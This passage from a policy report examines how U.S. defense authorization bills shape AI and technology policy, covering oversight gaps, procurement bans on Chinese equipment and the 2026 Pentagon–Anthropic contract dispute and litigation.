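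That argument is persuasive, and it would apply even if every stake had a clear legal basis. But dropping the provisions would not stop the Pentagon from buying stakes, because it bought its existing ones without them. A ban on using the industrial-base fund would probably restrain the department more than leaving the provisions out. The coalition might do better to ask for that ban without the new account.

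The limits also leave out the largest case, the government's stake in Intel, because they apply only to the Pentagon and most of the money for that stake came from the Commerce Department. The new account's $250 million is less than 3 percent of the Intel deal.

### Are security items better funded?

Defense as a whole gets more money than civilian research. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion for the Defense Department for fiscal 2027, including $92 billion more than the administration's discretionary request. That $92 billion is roughly ten times the National Science Foundation's annual budget.

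Including a civilian program in the NDAA doesn't give it access to defense money, because its usual appropriations subcommittee still decides its funding. NSF and NIST compete for funding with NASA, the FBI and the federal prisons, and Treasury's investment office competes with the IRS.

The FY2021 NDAA is a fairly good test of whether the choice of bill affects later funding, because it authorized the chip subsidies and included the AI Initiative Act. Both measures gave most of the work to civilian agencies and had bipartisan support. Congress provided $50 billion to Commerce for chips but only a fraction of the authorized sums for AI research, so the choice of bill can't explain the difference. The CHIPS and Science Act supports the same conclusion, since it funded the chip programs but only set funding targets for science.

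Security arguments might explain some of it, since members took the danger of losing access to Taiwan's factories very seriously, but both measures had such arguments. Chips also had large companies promising factories and jobs in particular states, and car buyers could see the shortage for themselves. Some chip programs still fared poorly, and the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) notes that Congress had not fully funded all the programs in the 2022 act. A military purpose doesn't guarantee money even within the Pentagon, where the steering committee on advanced AI has no dedicated budget.

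How Congress provides the money seems to matter more than the label. Congress gave the chip programs several years of emergency funding at once, while AI research has to secure funding every year. One-time funding also has drawbacks. Senate appropriators complain that almost a year after a 2025 budget law passed, the Pentagon had committed only half of the law's one-time funds. They also say companies invest more readily when funding is steady. Chipmakers could soon make the same complaint about their own subsidies.

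### What defense research spending does to private research

Some supporters of using defense bills to set civilian technology policy argue that military spending is unusually good for civilian innovation. Economists have tested versions of this claim with better data than the Sematech studies had.

Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2025), asked whether government research money leads companies to spend more of their own or replaces it. They used data on 26 industries in OECD countries and on individual French companies. Simply comparing government and company spending would be misleading, because governments may fund an industry just when its prospects are improving and companies would have spent more anyway.

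To get around this, they predicted each industry's defense research funding from the national total and the industry's usual share of it, then checked whether private spending rose and fell with the predicted funding. When a country's total defense research budget rises, industries that usually get a large share, such as aerospace, can expect a large increase, while food companies can expect almost none. The total tends to depend more on wars and politics than on the commercial prospects of any one industry.

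"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" reports that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led to about 5 to 6 percent more privately funded research. A 2019 version of the paper estimated 4.3 percent. The effect in dollars depends on how much the government and companies already spend in an industry. Suppose the government pays for $1 billion of an industry's research and companies pay for $3 billion. An extra $100 million from the government would then bring $150 million to $180 million from companies. If companies were paying for only $500 million, it would bring $25 million to $30 million.

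Moretti and colleagues found that defense R&D funding led companies to spend more of their own money on R&D and modestly raised productivity. Irwin and Klenow found that members of Sematech, a semiconductor research consortium, seemed to spend less. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Sematech, unlike most defense contracts, was designed to let companies share work.

The study's main weakness is that defense research budgets often grow along with weapons purchases. A company that expects to sell more fighter jets has a reason to do more research even without a research contract, and the study can only partly separate the effect of research funding from that of purchases. The estimate is also an average over industries and countries, so it doesn't show what another $100 million for military AI would do today, when the largest AI companies already spend far more on research than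 the Pentagon could add.

### Letting companies propose the technology

*Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2021) examines how the military spends its research money. The Air Force runs competitions for small companies under the federal Small Business Innovation Research program. In conventional competitions, it describes the technology it wants, often in great detail. In 2018 it also began holding open competitions, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might use.

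Evaluators score every proposal, and the Air Force funds those above a cutoff. Companies just above and just below the cutoff should be similar, so the researchers compared them to estimate the effect of winning. An open award raised a company's chance of getting venture capital in roughly the next two years by about 5 percentage points, and its chance of a later Pentagon contract outside the small-business program by about 7 points. Conventional awards had no measurable effect on either, although they made a company more likely to win another small-business award. The first open awards were smaller, at about $50,000 compared with $150,000 for conventional awards.

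Open competitions attracted younger companies with fewer earlier awards, which might explain the difference even if openness itself had no benefit. The researchers checked this by measuring how specific the conventional topics were, and found better results where the Air Force had described its needs loosely. This makes openness a more convincing explanation, but the evidence covers only one military service over a few years. Venture capital is also an imperfect measure of success because the Air Force may sometimes need a part that has no other buyers.

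If the result holds more widely, it gives some support to the Mansfield Amendment's critics, who worry that requiring a specific military purpose makes research less useful. It also suggests that a Pentagon program to fund AI safety tools should probably let companies describe the problems they can solve.

### The legacy of wartime research

The study that covers the longest period is Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat's *America, Jump-Started* (2023), which examines the Office of Scientific Research and Development. During the Second World War, the office signed more than 2,200 contracts, worth over half a billion dollars at the time, for work on radar, penicillin and many other technologies. Gross and Sampat identified the resulting patents and compared places and technologies that received a lot of the money with those that received less.

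After the war, patenting grew faster in the places and fields where the office had spent most, and new companies and manufacturing jobs followed. The gap in patenting lasted until at least the 1970s because private inventors and later federal agencies kept building on the same technologies.

The office sought out the strongest laboratories, such as MIT's, which might have pulled ahead anyway. Gross and Sampat account for earlier patenting, but this can't fully capture promise that had not yet shown up in patents. The war also makes it hard to generalize. The government had funded little research before and was now doing so on an exceptional scale, so an extra radar contract in 1942 probably changed more than an extra AI contract would now.

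### Defense money is not the same as a defense bill

All these studies measure the effects of spending, and none compares a program in an NDAA with a similar one in another law. Most of the countries in Moretti and colleagues' data have no equivalent of the NDAA. The Air Force ran its open and conventional competitions under the same small-business program, so a difference in law can't explain why one worked better. President Roosevelt created the wartime research office by executive order and put a civilian engineer, Vannevar Bush, in charge of it.

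The distinction matters most for programs like those in the AI Initiative Act, which passed in a defense bill but is carried out by civilian agencies with civilian money. Evidence that defense research encourages private research is almost no help in judging whether NSF's AI grants benefit from having been included in the NDAA.

The studies also don't show that only military research money has these effects. Howell used the same method in an earlier paper, *Financing Innovation* (2017), to study the Energy Department's small-business grants. An early-stage grant raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from about 10 percent to 19 percent, a larger gain than she and her colleagues found for the Air Force's open awards. The companies, years and technologies were different, so the two estimates can't show which department spends its money better.

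## Audits of implementation and gaps in oversight

Agencies are often late in carrying out Congress's instructions on AI, whether those come in defense bills or other legislation. Defense bills have added other problems, mainly by exempting many military and intelligence systems from civilian rules. The exemption began in 1981, long before most of the technology it now covers existed.

### The Warner Amendment

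The Brooks Act of 1965 put the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, in charge of how federal agencies bought computers. In 1981 Congress exempted some of the Pentagon's purchases through a rider to the FY1982 defense authorization act, known as the Warner Amendment after Senator John Warner, a Virginia Republican. It covered computers for:

- intelligence
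- making and breaking codes for national security
- command and control of military forces
- weapons, if the computer was an integral part of one
- anything else "critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions", except routine business such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel

The last category was vague, and the Pentagon decided what it meant. GAO's *Agreement Needed on DOD Guidelines For Exempting Certain ADP Equipment* (1982) reports that the military services applied different tests and that senior Pentagon officials settled doubtful cases. The Pentagon's guidelines exempted any computer that directly supported the military's worldwide command system, including an upgrade for booking passengers on military flights. DARPA replied that it had no exempt systems and planned none. GAO warned that parts of the guidelines were open to abuse and recommended that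 the Pentagon get GSA and the White House budget office to agree to the guidelines.

GAO's *ADP Procurement* (1986) found that the 141 computer purchases the Pentagon had made under its exemption from the Brooks Act took about as long as purchases under the act and attracted about as much competition.

For some years, at least, a company that objected to a Pentagon purchase could go to GSA's board of contract appeals, so the Pentagon did not have the final say. A federal appeals court noted in *Cyberchron Corporation v. The United States* (1989) that the board had the authority to determine whether the Brooks Act covered a purchase.

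### How the exemption became a category of system

Congress replaced the Brooks Act with the computing provisions of the *Clinger Cohen Act of 1996*, which it passed as Division E of the FY1996 NDAA. GSA and its appeals board lost their control over computer purchases. But Congress kept the Warner Amendment's list and turned it into a definition of national security systems. The amendment history in Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020) shows that Congress replaced wording that the Brooks Act "is not applicable" to certain purchases with wording on what "the term 'national security systems' means". A matching definition elsewhere in the 1996 act covered systems at every federal agency, and other laws could then refer to it.

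William Cohen, the Maine Republican who wrote the new law, thought the exemption had lost its purpose, since it had existed to free the Pentagon from GSA and now every agency was free. He told the Senate that he had kept it "reluctantly" as part of a compromise with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies (U.S. Senate, *Cloture Motion*, 1996). He also pointed out that the budget office could still hold agencies accountable for these systems through the budget.

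The Pentagon tried to widen the definition before the new law took effect. One of its offices got an amendment into the House's FY1997 defense bill that would have extended the definition to any system handling classified information. According to Nextgov's *DOD loses bid to expand exemptions* (1996), an industry source thought this could include payroll systems, and a Senate aide said House staff had wrongly believed the Senate had agreed to the amendment. The attempt failed after Cohen got the Senate to adopt an amendment reversing the change.

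It succeeded in another form four years later, when Cohen was Secretary of Defense. The FY2001 NDAA included the Government Information Security Reform Act, which required agencies to run computer security programs and have independent evaluators test them every year. For national security systems and other classified systems, the act moved the budget office's supervisory role to the Secretary of Defense and the head of the CIA.

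That law expired after two years. Congress replaced it with the Federal Information Security Management Act, part of the E-Government Act of 2002, which was not a defense bill. The 2002 act added classified systems to the definition of a national security system and extended the definition to systems that contractors run for an agency. The exception for routine business applies only to the "critical to military or intelligence missions" category, so a payroll system always protected under the rules for classified information now counts as a national security system. The FY2026 NDAA uses the current version of this definition when it bans the Chinese AI model DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' national security systems.

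### What the exemption means for AI

An agency generally decides for itself whether a system qualifies as a national security system, using a checklist that NIST published in 2003. Auditors and congressional committees can question the decision. A General Services Administration board used to rule on such decisions, but no outside board does so now.

Suppose a benefits office and an intelligence agency buy the same AI translation model. The benefits office uses it to read applications on an ordinary network, and the intelligence agency uses it to read intercepted messages on a classified one. The benefits office must list the model in a public inventory of its AI uses and follow NIST's security standards. If the translations affect people's rights, rules issued by the White House budget office in 2025 also require the benefits office to test the model before use and monitor it afterwards.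 None of these requirements applies to the intelligence agency. The budget office's AI rules exclude national security systems, and military and intelligence officials write the security standards for those systems.

There are good reasons for some of these exemptions. A public list of the AI tools that American spies use would be very helpful to foreign governments. But a system can be kept off a public list and still be tested.

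The civilian AI laws passed in defense bills use more than one kind of exemption. The Advancing American AI Act exempts the intelligence agencies by name, whatever system they use, and lets other agencies withhold national security information from their public AI inventories. President Trump's 2020 order on trustworthy AI, which first required the inventories, excluded both the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

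An earlier NDAA had already required the Pentagon to list its AI projects. In an article on CSET's website, the policy analyst Gregory Allen says Congress found the list useful and wanted the same from civilian agencies. In that case, the defense bill extended a transparency rule from the military to civilian agencies, although the military's list is not public in the same way.

### The intelligence agencies' new rules

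Congress set some AI rules for the intelligence agencies in sections 6602 and 6603 of the annual intelligence bill, which it attached to the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025).

Section 6602 requires the head of each intelligence agency to "track and evaluate" how well its AI performs, including whether it is safe, fair, lawful and trustworthy. It also tells officials to find AI systems that several agencies could share, and to write model contract terms to make agencies less dependent on a single supplier. Agencies receive these terms only "for consideration", so they don't have to use them.

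Section 6603 requires that the intelligence agencies' existing AI policies apply "to the greatest extent possible" to commercially available models that agencies run on classified networks. A senior official must also set testing standards "in proportion to risk" for common uses such as translation and recognizing objects in images. The section doesn't set a minimum score, define the risks or give a deadline for the standards. The Director of National Intelligence revises the policies only as the Director "considers necessary".

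In *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, Toh (2025), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, calls this framework "threadbare" compared with a 2024 Biden White House memorandum. The memorandum named specific risks, such as unlawful discrimination, and required safeguards including independent reviews and whistleblower protection, though agencies could waive them. Toh still welcomes the two sections because they make AI oversight in these agencies a matter of law as well as presidential policy. This seems right, since a president can withdraw a memorandum in a day, and the future of Biden's was uncertain as of December 2025.

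*Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by ARI, a group that campaigns for AI rules, describes section 6602 as including documentation of a system's limitations and data sources. The enacted section has no such requirement, so ARI may have been describing an earlier draft.

More seriously, neither section requires a report to Congress. An agency could evaluate its translation model badly, or not at all, and no committee would automatically find out. The intelligence committees can request information, but they have to know what to ask about.

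Other parts of the same intelligence bill show that Congress could have written stricter oversight into the AI sections. Section 6621 requires six intelligence officials to measure how successfully their agencies adopt new technology and to brief Congress within a year, so the committees will hear how fast the agencies adopt it but not necessarily how safely. The section that lets the CIA act against drones near its sites is far stricter. The CIA must report every 90 days on what it did, whether it harmed anyone's property and how it protected civil liberties. The reports go to members of the Judiciary, Transportation and other civilian committees as well as the intelligence committees. If the CIA fails to update its list of protected sites on time, it loses the authority until it does, and the authority ends in 2027 regardless.

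### Counting fulfilled duties

The best count of agencies' compliance with AI rules covers rules from outside the defense bill, so it can serve as a comparison. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) listed every duty in two of President Trump's executive orders and in the AI in Government Act, which Congress passed in a large 2020 spending bill. In late 2022 they searched for public evidence that officials had fulfilled each of the 45 duties.

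| Source of the duties | Fulfilled | Not fulfilled | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order on AI leadership (2019) | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| Order on trustworthy AI (2020) | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| AI in Government Act (2020) | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 7 | 26 |

These counts come from the article's percentages. (Its text gives 11 fulfilled duties, which doesn't fit the percentages, and its own table seems to have the "implemented" and "not implemented" headings the wrong way round.)

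Agencies may have privately done some of the work marked "unclear", since many of the duties had no deadline or publication requirement. The count also treats a minor report as equal to a major policy. But officials had missed all four firm deadlines in the AI in Government Act. One was for the budget office's guidance on how agencies should buy and use AI, which was due in October 2021 and issued in March 2024.

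Lawrence and her colleagues also looked for the public inventories that the 2020 order required. About three-quarters of 220 agencies and sub-agencies had not published one, though many of those may not have used AI. Of the 49 that an earlier study had found using AI, 23 had no inventory. Customs and Border Protection had described its facial recognition system for travelers on a public website, but its department's inventory omitted the system.

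They blame a shortage of expertise and leadership, made worse by unclear rules. One of these was the broad definition of AI that the 2020 order took from the FY2019 NDAA, which left agencies to work out for themselves which of their systems counted. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration listed 36 uses of AI, while NIST, which is in the same department and writes AI guidance for other organizations, listed none.

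### What GAO found

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reviewed 23 large civilian agencies. Ten had met all the AI requirements that GAO checked, 12 had met some, and one was exempt. Twenty agencies reported about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI, but only five gave complete information about every use. Two listed uses that they later decided were not AI.

GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. By July 2025, about 19 months later, agencies had carried out four of them, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). GAO can publish its findings and report them to Congress, but it can't force an agency to act.

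The 2025 report also identified 94 current government-wide AI requirements, which came from five laws, six executive orders and three sets of guidance. Officials at the budget office and the White House science office, which are responsible for many of the requirements, declined to meet the auditors, although the science office sent written comments. GAO did not test whether agencies had met the requirements, so there is no recent equivalent of the 2022 count.

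The 2023 review left out the Pentagon because GAO had recently audited it separately. Those audits found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI and had not defined which employees belonged to its AI workforce. Its record therefore looks much like the civilian agencies', even though the Armed Services committees write a law about the Pentagon every year.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers both military and civilian agencies. Their use of AI had more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, but they were not collecting lessons from earlier purchases for others to use. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* describes a case at the Federal Emergency Management Agency, where officials could not share some of a mapping model's results with state and federal partners because the agency had not obtained the necessary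 data rights when it signed the contract. Section 6602's model contract terms are meant to prevent such problems in the intelligence agencies, but those agencies can choose not to use them.

### Did the defense bill's inventory rule work better?

Agencies' inventories of their AI uses offer a rough test of whether agencies comply more with a requirement once a defense bill makes it law. The inventories began under the 2020 order. Congress wrote the requirement into law through the Advancing American AI Act in December 2022, when roughly half the agencies known to use AI were ignoring it. By 2025, 41 agencies had published more than 3,600 uses, about five times as many as in 2023, according to Brookings (2026).

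Much of that increase must reflect the spread of AI, since agencies that use more AI have more to list. Lawrence and colleagues had also published an early version of their findings in December 2022, and several agencies posted inventories soon afterwards. All but one were large agencies whose finances the White House budget office supervises closely, which suggests pressure from the White House mattered too. But putting the rule in a defense bill evidently did not stop civilian agencies from following it.

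The same act requires the budget office to brief congressional committees on its safeguards for AI contracts, quarterly until the safeguards are in place and then annually until December 2027. This design is much better than section 6602's, because the committees will notice if a briefing doesn't happen.

### The National AI Initiative Act's duties

Lawrence and colleagues left the National AI Initiative Act out of their count, explaining that the act had already assigned the National AI Advisory Committee to track its progress.

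The committee started work in April 2022. In January 2025 it approved a draft report with advice for the new Trump administration, according to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). NIST's page on the committee, last updated in July 2026, listed no scheduled meetings, and anyone who wanted the members' names had to request them by email. The committee may be working in private, but there was little public sign that anyone was tracking the act's progress.

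Congress can be fairly sure that the committee will continue to exist, but the law evidently can't make an administration use it. The *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024) cites the section of the act that requires the committee, and a president can't abolish a committee that a law requires, as The Fulcrum explained after the administration ended one at GSA that no law required.

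This problem extends beyond AI and defense bills. The administration has ended more than 100 committees that advised science agencies, according to a *Nature* analysis described in AAU's *National Science Board Dismissals Call Attention to Broader Issue*.

NIST did better with its voluntary risk management framework, which it published in January 2023, within weeks of the two-year deadline. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. The act requires NIST to cover bias and fairness, so NIST could not drop those two subjects entirely without a change in the law.

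The research computing resource is harder to judge because the act required only a plan, which the task force delivered. NSF runs a pilot version of the resource and has since announced an operations center to expand it, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). The CREATE AI Act, a bill to establish the resource permanently, passed the Science Committee in 2024. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025, but it had not become law. Agencies therefore did somewhat more than the act required, though with much less money than the task force wanted.

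On this evidence, agencies have a better record of implementing the Initiative Act than the AI in Government Act. The Initiative Act assigned clearly defined products to organizations that were good at making them. NIST regularly writes technical frameworks, while the AI in Government Act required the budget office to produce a new policy for the whole government. This difference in tasks explains the difference in results at least as well as the choice of bill does.

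### Which gaps come from the defense bill

Defense bills created the national security system exemption and carried it forward twice, but it is less clear that they are the reason it still exists. Congress broadened the definition in 2002 in an ordinary law about civilian computing, and presidents of both parties have since included similar exemptions in their own AI rules. If Warner's rider had failed in 1981, Congress would almost certainly have exempted weapons and spy systems some other way.

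The attempt to widen the exemption in 1996 is better evidence against using the defense bill. Pentagon officials got a major change into the House bill without the knowledge of the people responsible for the subject in the Senate. That would have been harder in a separate bill on government computing, which the armed services committees would not have written. The attempt failed because the senator who wrote the original law was still in office and noticed the change.

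The defense bill most strongly affects who receives reports. The Armed Services committees write most of the text and tend to direct reports to themselves and the defense appropriators. Only those committees receive the Pentagon's briefings on its method for assessing AI models and its notices when it waives its rules on autonomous weapons. This makes sense for weapons, but less so for commercial AI models that civilian agencies also buy.

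Still, a defense bill can require reports to many committees. The Initiative Act's annual report goes to 15, and the CIA's drone reports go to ten. With one added sentence, negotiators could have the Pentagon's model assessments sent to the Science and Commerce committees as well, and classified details could stay in an annex.

Every kind of law creates duties that nobody follows up on. Deadlines were missed under the AI in Government Act, which was not part of a defense bill, and agencies also ignored parts of the executive orders. In theory, a civilian rider is more likely to be neglected, because the committee that put it in the defense bill may not care about it later. The Initiative Act fits that theory poorly, because the House Science Committee still treats it as its own law. In January 2026, the committee questioned the director of the White House science office at a hearing held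 partly to prepare for renewing the act.

However, the Science Committee had written the act, and a rider that no civilian committee wrote might have nobody to look after it. No existing study settles this, because nobody has counted how many duties in defense riders were fulfilled, as Lawrence and colleagues did for the other rules. GAO's list of 94 requirements includes many from both the Initiative Act and the Advancing American AI Act, so auditors could use it to begin that count for civilian agencies. For sections 6602 and 6603, they would need access to the intelligence agencies' own records.

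## Contracts, research restrictions and surveys on the civil-military line

Defense bills also affect companies and universities, mostly by setting conditions on federal money. An organization that doesn't want the money can usually ignore the conditions, but about 388,000 businesses and other organizations had registered to sell to the government by early 2020.

### Section 889 and equipment used anywhere

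Section 889 of the FY2019 NDAA restricts equipment from five Chinese companies. Huawei and ZTE make telecommunications equipment, while Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua mostly make radios and security cameras. Part A bars federal agencies from buying products or services that rely on this equipment. Part B, which took effect in August 2020, bars agencies from contracting with any company that uses the equipment as a substantial or essential part of any system. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2020) explains that Part B applies even if the company's use of the equipment is unrelated to its federal work. The ban covers civilian agencies as well as the Pentagon, and it applies to contracts of any size.

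Suppose a rural phone company has a contract to repair two-way radios for the Forest Service. The radios are American, so Part A allows the contract. But the company also uses Huawei base stations in its mobile network for local farmers, so Part B bars the Forest Service from renewing the contract. An association of rural wireless carriers estimated that the rule would affect at least a quarter of its members.

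The phone company could replace its base stations, give up its federal customer or seek a waiver. To get a waiver, it had to explain why it needed more time, list all the banned equipment it used and submit a plan for removing it. The Forest Service's parent agency then had to consult the intelligence director's office and notify Congress. The agency's waiver could not last beyond August 13, 2022, though the intelligence director can grant waivers with no end date. If the phone company had been a subcontractor, Part B would not have applied to it, because the ban covers only companies that contract directly with the agency.

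Section 889 is less strict about grants than about contracts. Agencies can't let recipients spend grant or loan money on the banned equipment, according to Feldesman's *Section 889, The “Huawei Ban” in Federal Contracts*. A university that already has Hikvision cameras can therefore still receive a research grant.

### What section 889 cost

The agencies that wrote the rule estimated that Part B would cost contractors at least $12 billion in the first year and $2.4 billion in each later year. They expected the government's own costs to be nearly as high.

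Most of the $12 billion is the cost of filling in one form. The agencies assumed that 102,792 contractors would each submit it 378 times a year, spending three hours each time at $94.76 an hour, which comes to about $11 billion. They planned to let companies make the declaration once a year instead. If every contractor did that, and it still took each of them three hours, the cost would be about $29 million a year.

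The estimate also leaves out the cost of finding and replacing equipment, because the agencies had no reliable data on it. That cost would worry the rural phone company most. Because the $12 billion omits it and probably overstates the cost of paperwork, the figure is a poor guide to the true cost.

A separate program gives a better idea of replacement costs. Under a 2020 law, the Federal Communications Commission reimburses smaller carriers for removing Huawei and ZTE equipment. In 2022 it put the eligible costs at $4.98 billion, but Congress had provided only $1.9 billion. The FY2025 NDAA let the commission borrow up to $3.08 billion for the rest, an unusual case of a defense authorization act supplying money. Not all of this cost comes from section 889, because the carriers had to remove the equipment whether or not they had federal contracts.

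Kim's *Mind Your Due Diligence* discusses how a contractor that wrongly declares itself free of the equipment may violate the False Claims Act, the main law against defrauding the government. The rule requires only a "reasonable inquiry" into the information a company already has, and the inquiry doesn't have to include an audit.

A decent argument for including equipment that contractors use elsewhere is that they often hold government data on their ordinary networks, where a foreign intelligence service could steal it. This argument is much weaker for a company that repairs radios. The agencies themselves expected some companies to stop selling to the government, and thought this risk might be greatest among innovative technology firms, which the Pentagon was trying to recruit.

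### Lists of Chinese companies and universities

Section 1260H of the FY2021 NDAA requires the Pentagon to publish a list of Chinese military companies that operate in the United States. The list replaced a similar one that Congress had required in the FY1999 act. In January 2025 it had 134 companies, including the battery maker CATL and Tencent, which is best known for games and messaging. Both said they were not military companies.

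Being on the list doesn't by itself bar a firm from doing business with American companies, but later defense acts have added consequences. The FY2024 act bars the Pentagon from contracting with listed companies starting June 30, 2026, and from buying their products through other suppliers starting a year later. The FY2026 act directs the Secretary of Defense to consider adding companies that appear on certain other government lists, according to AAU's *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*. An error on one list could spread to another. In 2021 a federal judge blocked the Pentagon from treating the phone maker Xiaomi as a military company under the older law, after finding the Pentagon's evidence inadequate, and the government removed Xiaomi from that law's list.

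The university list comes from section 1286 of the FY2019 act, which originally required the Pentagon to work with universities on protecting researchers from foreign influence. Congress later required a list of foreign institutions that cause concern, and the Pentagon first published one in 2023. The FY2025 act restricted Pentagon funding for fundamental research (the kind that scientists normally publish) if it involves institutions on the list.

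Section 215 of the FY2026 act continues this restriction, which AAU says applies when a researcher receives support from a listed institution. For example, a materials scientist with a Pentagon grant who also takes a stipend from a listed Chinese university could lose the grant. This section would not put a National Science Foundation grant at risk, though NSF has its own rules.

### Effects on research with China

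No study seems to have isolated the effect of the section 1286 list. The best evidence comes from investigations by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which in 2018 began questioning scientists about undisclosed ties to China. In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (2024), Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts, Ye Wang and Eddie Yang examined the publications of more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021. After the investigations began, scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. The gap was larger when the study took the influence of the publications into account.

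The comparison included only scientists with foreign collaborators, which helps rule out a general decline in international work. But the pandemic and worsening U.S.-China relations could have affected work with China more than work with other countries, so the investigations may not explain the whole gap.

Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in late 2021 and early 2022 for *Caught in the crossfire* (2023). About 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. People who felt strongly may have been more likely to respond, and having thought about leaving does not mean that someone will leave. The survey also followed the China Initiative, a Justice Department program that had prosecuted several professors.

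Neither the NIH investigations nor the China Initiative came from a defense bill. A published list might cause less fear than a criminal investigation, since a scientist can check it before agreeing to a project. But a list could still have some of the same effect if universities discourage all work with China to avoid examining each case.

### The DeepSeek ban

Section 1532 of the FY2026 act bans AI made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the department. The ban is narrower than Part B of section 889, because a contractor that uses DeepSeek to write advertisements for its civilian products can still sell to the Pentagon.

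The narrower ban is easier to justify but may be harder for contractors to comply with. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so an American software company can modify one and sell it under another name. A contractor can check a camera's label, but it may have to rely on its software supplier to say which model a product contains. A modified copy running on an American server would not send data to China as DeepSeek's own app could, although it might still have flaws or biases from its original training.

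### How the Anthropic contract broke down

The lists and bans described so far all concern foreign companies, but in 2026 the Pentagon used a supply-chain law against an American one, Anthropic. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had supplied defense and intelligence agencies since 2024 and in July 2025 received a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 its terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

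In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January 2026 strategy then required similar wording in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. It also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. For example, an agency might legally obtain each record of people's purchases and movements, then use AI to combine the records into individual profiles of millions of people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it wanted one.

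The Pentagon held that the law and accountable officials should decide how the military uses its tools, and that no supplier should have a veto. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would need to call the company in real time to get an exception. This would be a serious problem in the middle of an attack. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a vendor about Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei later told the department that the company did not object to that use.

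The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, makes the general argument well. It accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but says a company can't become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Contracts often limit what a buyer may do with software, so a restriction is not necessarily a veto. Still, the military has more reason than most customers to worry about a limit it might discover or have to interpret in an emergency.

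On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to meet national defense needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that Anthropic is both dangerous and essential.

Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon and some other agencies. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. According to Quartz (2026), the Pentagon had never before applied the label to an American company.

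The order quickly affected civilian work. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access to Claude, the Treasury stopped using it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorize it. The agencies lost access because of a dispute over military terms, even though veterans' services and nuclear licensing have little to do with autonomous weapons.

### Two laws and two rulings

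The Pentagon relied on two laws. The first, section 3252 of the military code, lets the Secretary of Defense exclude a supplier from national security systems, the category that grew out of the Warner Amendment, if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert those systems. It comes from the FY2011 NDAA. Congress made it permanent in the FY2019 act, according to the text reproduced on Wifcon, a federal contracting website, and amended it again in the FY2025 act, according to CounselStack. The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, was not part of a defense bill.

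Anthropic challenged the government's actions in two courts, with opposite results:

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Route through Congress | Defense bill | Separate law |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026, mostly for Anthropic | September 25, 2026, for the Pentagon |
| Next step | Government expected to contest it | Anthropic sought a rehearing on October 13 |

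Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied the company a fair process. She also held that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, and that the company did not fit section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk. Just Security had made a similar argument, pointing out that the negotiations failed over terms of use and that the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months.

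The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic presented uncontradicted evidence that it can't access a model after delivering it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models whose workings people can't fully inspect, but argued that it could not trust Anthropic. Michael had emailed Amodei "we are very close here" about the contract on March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation.

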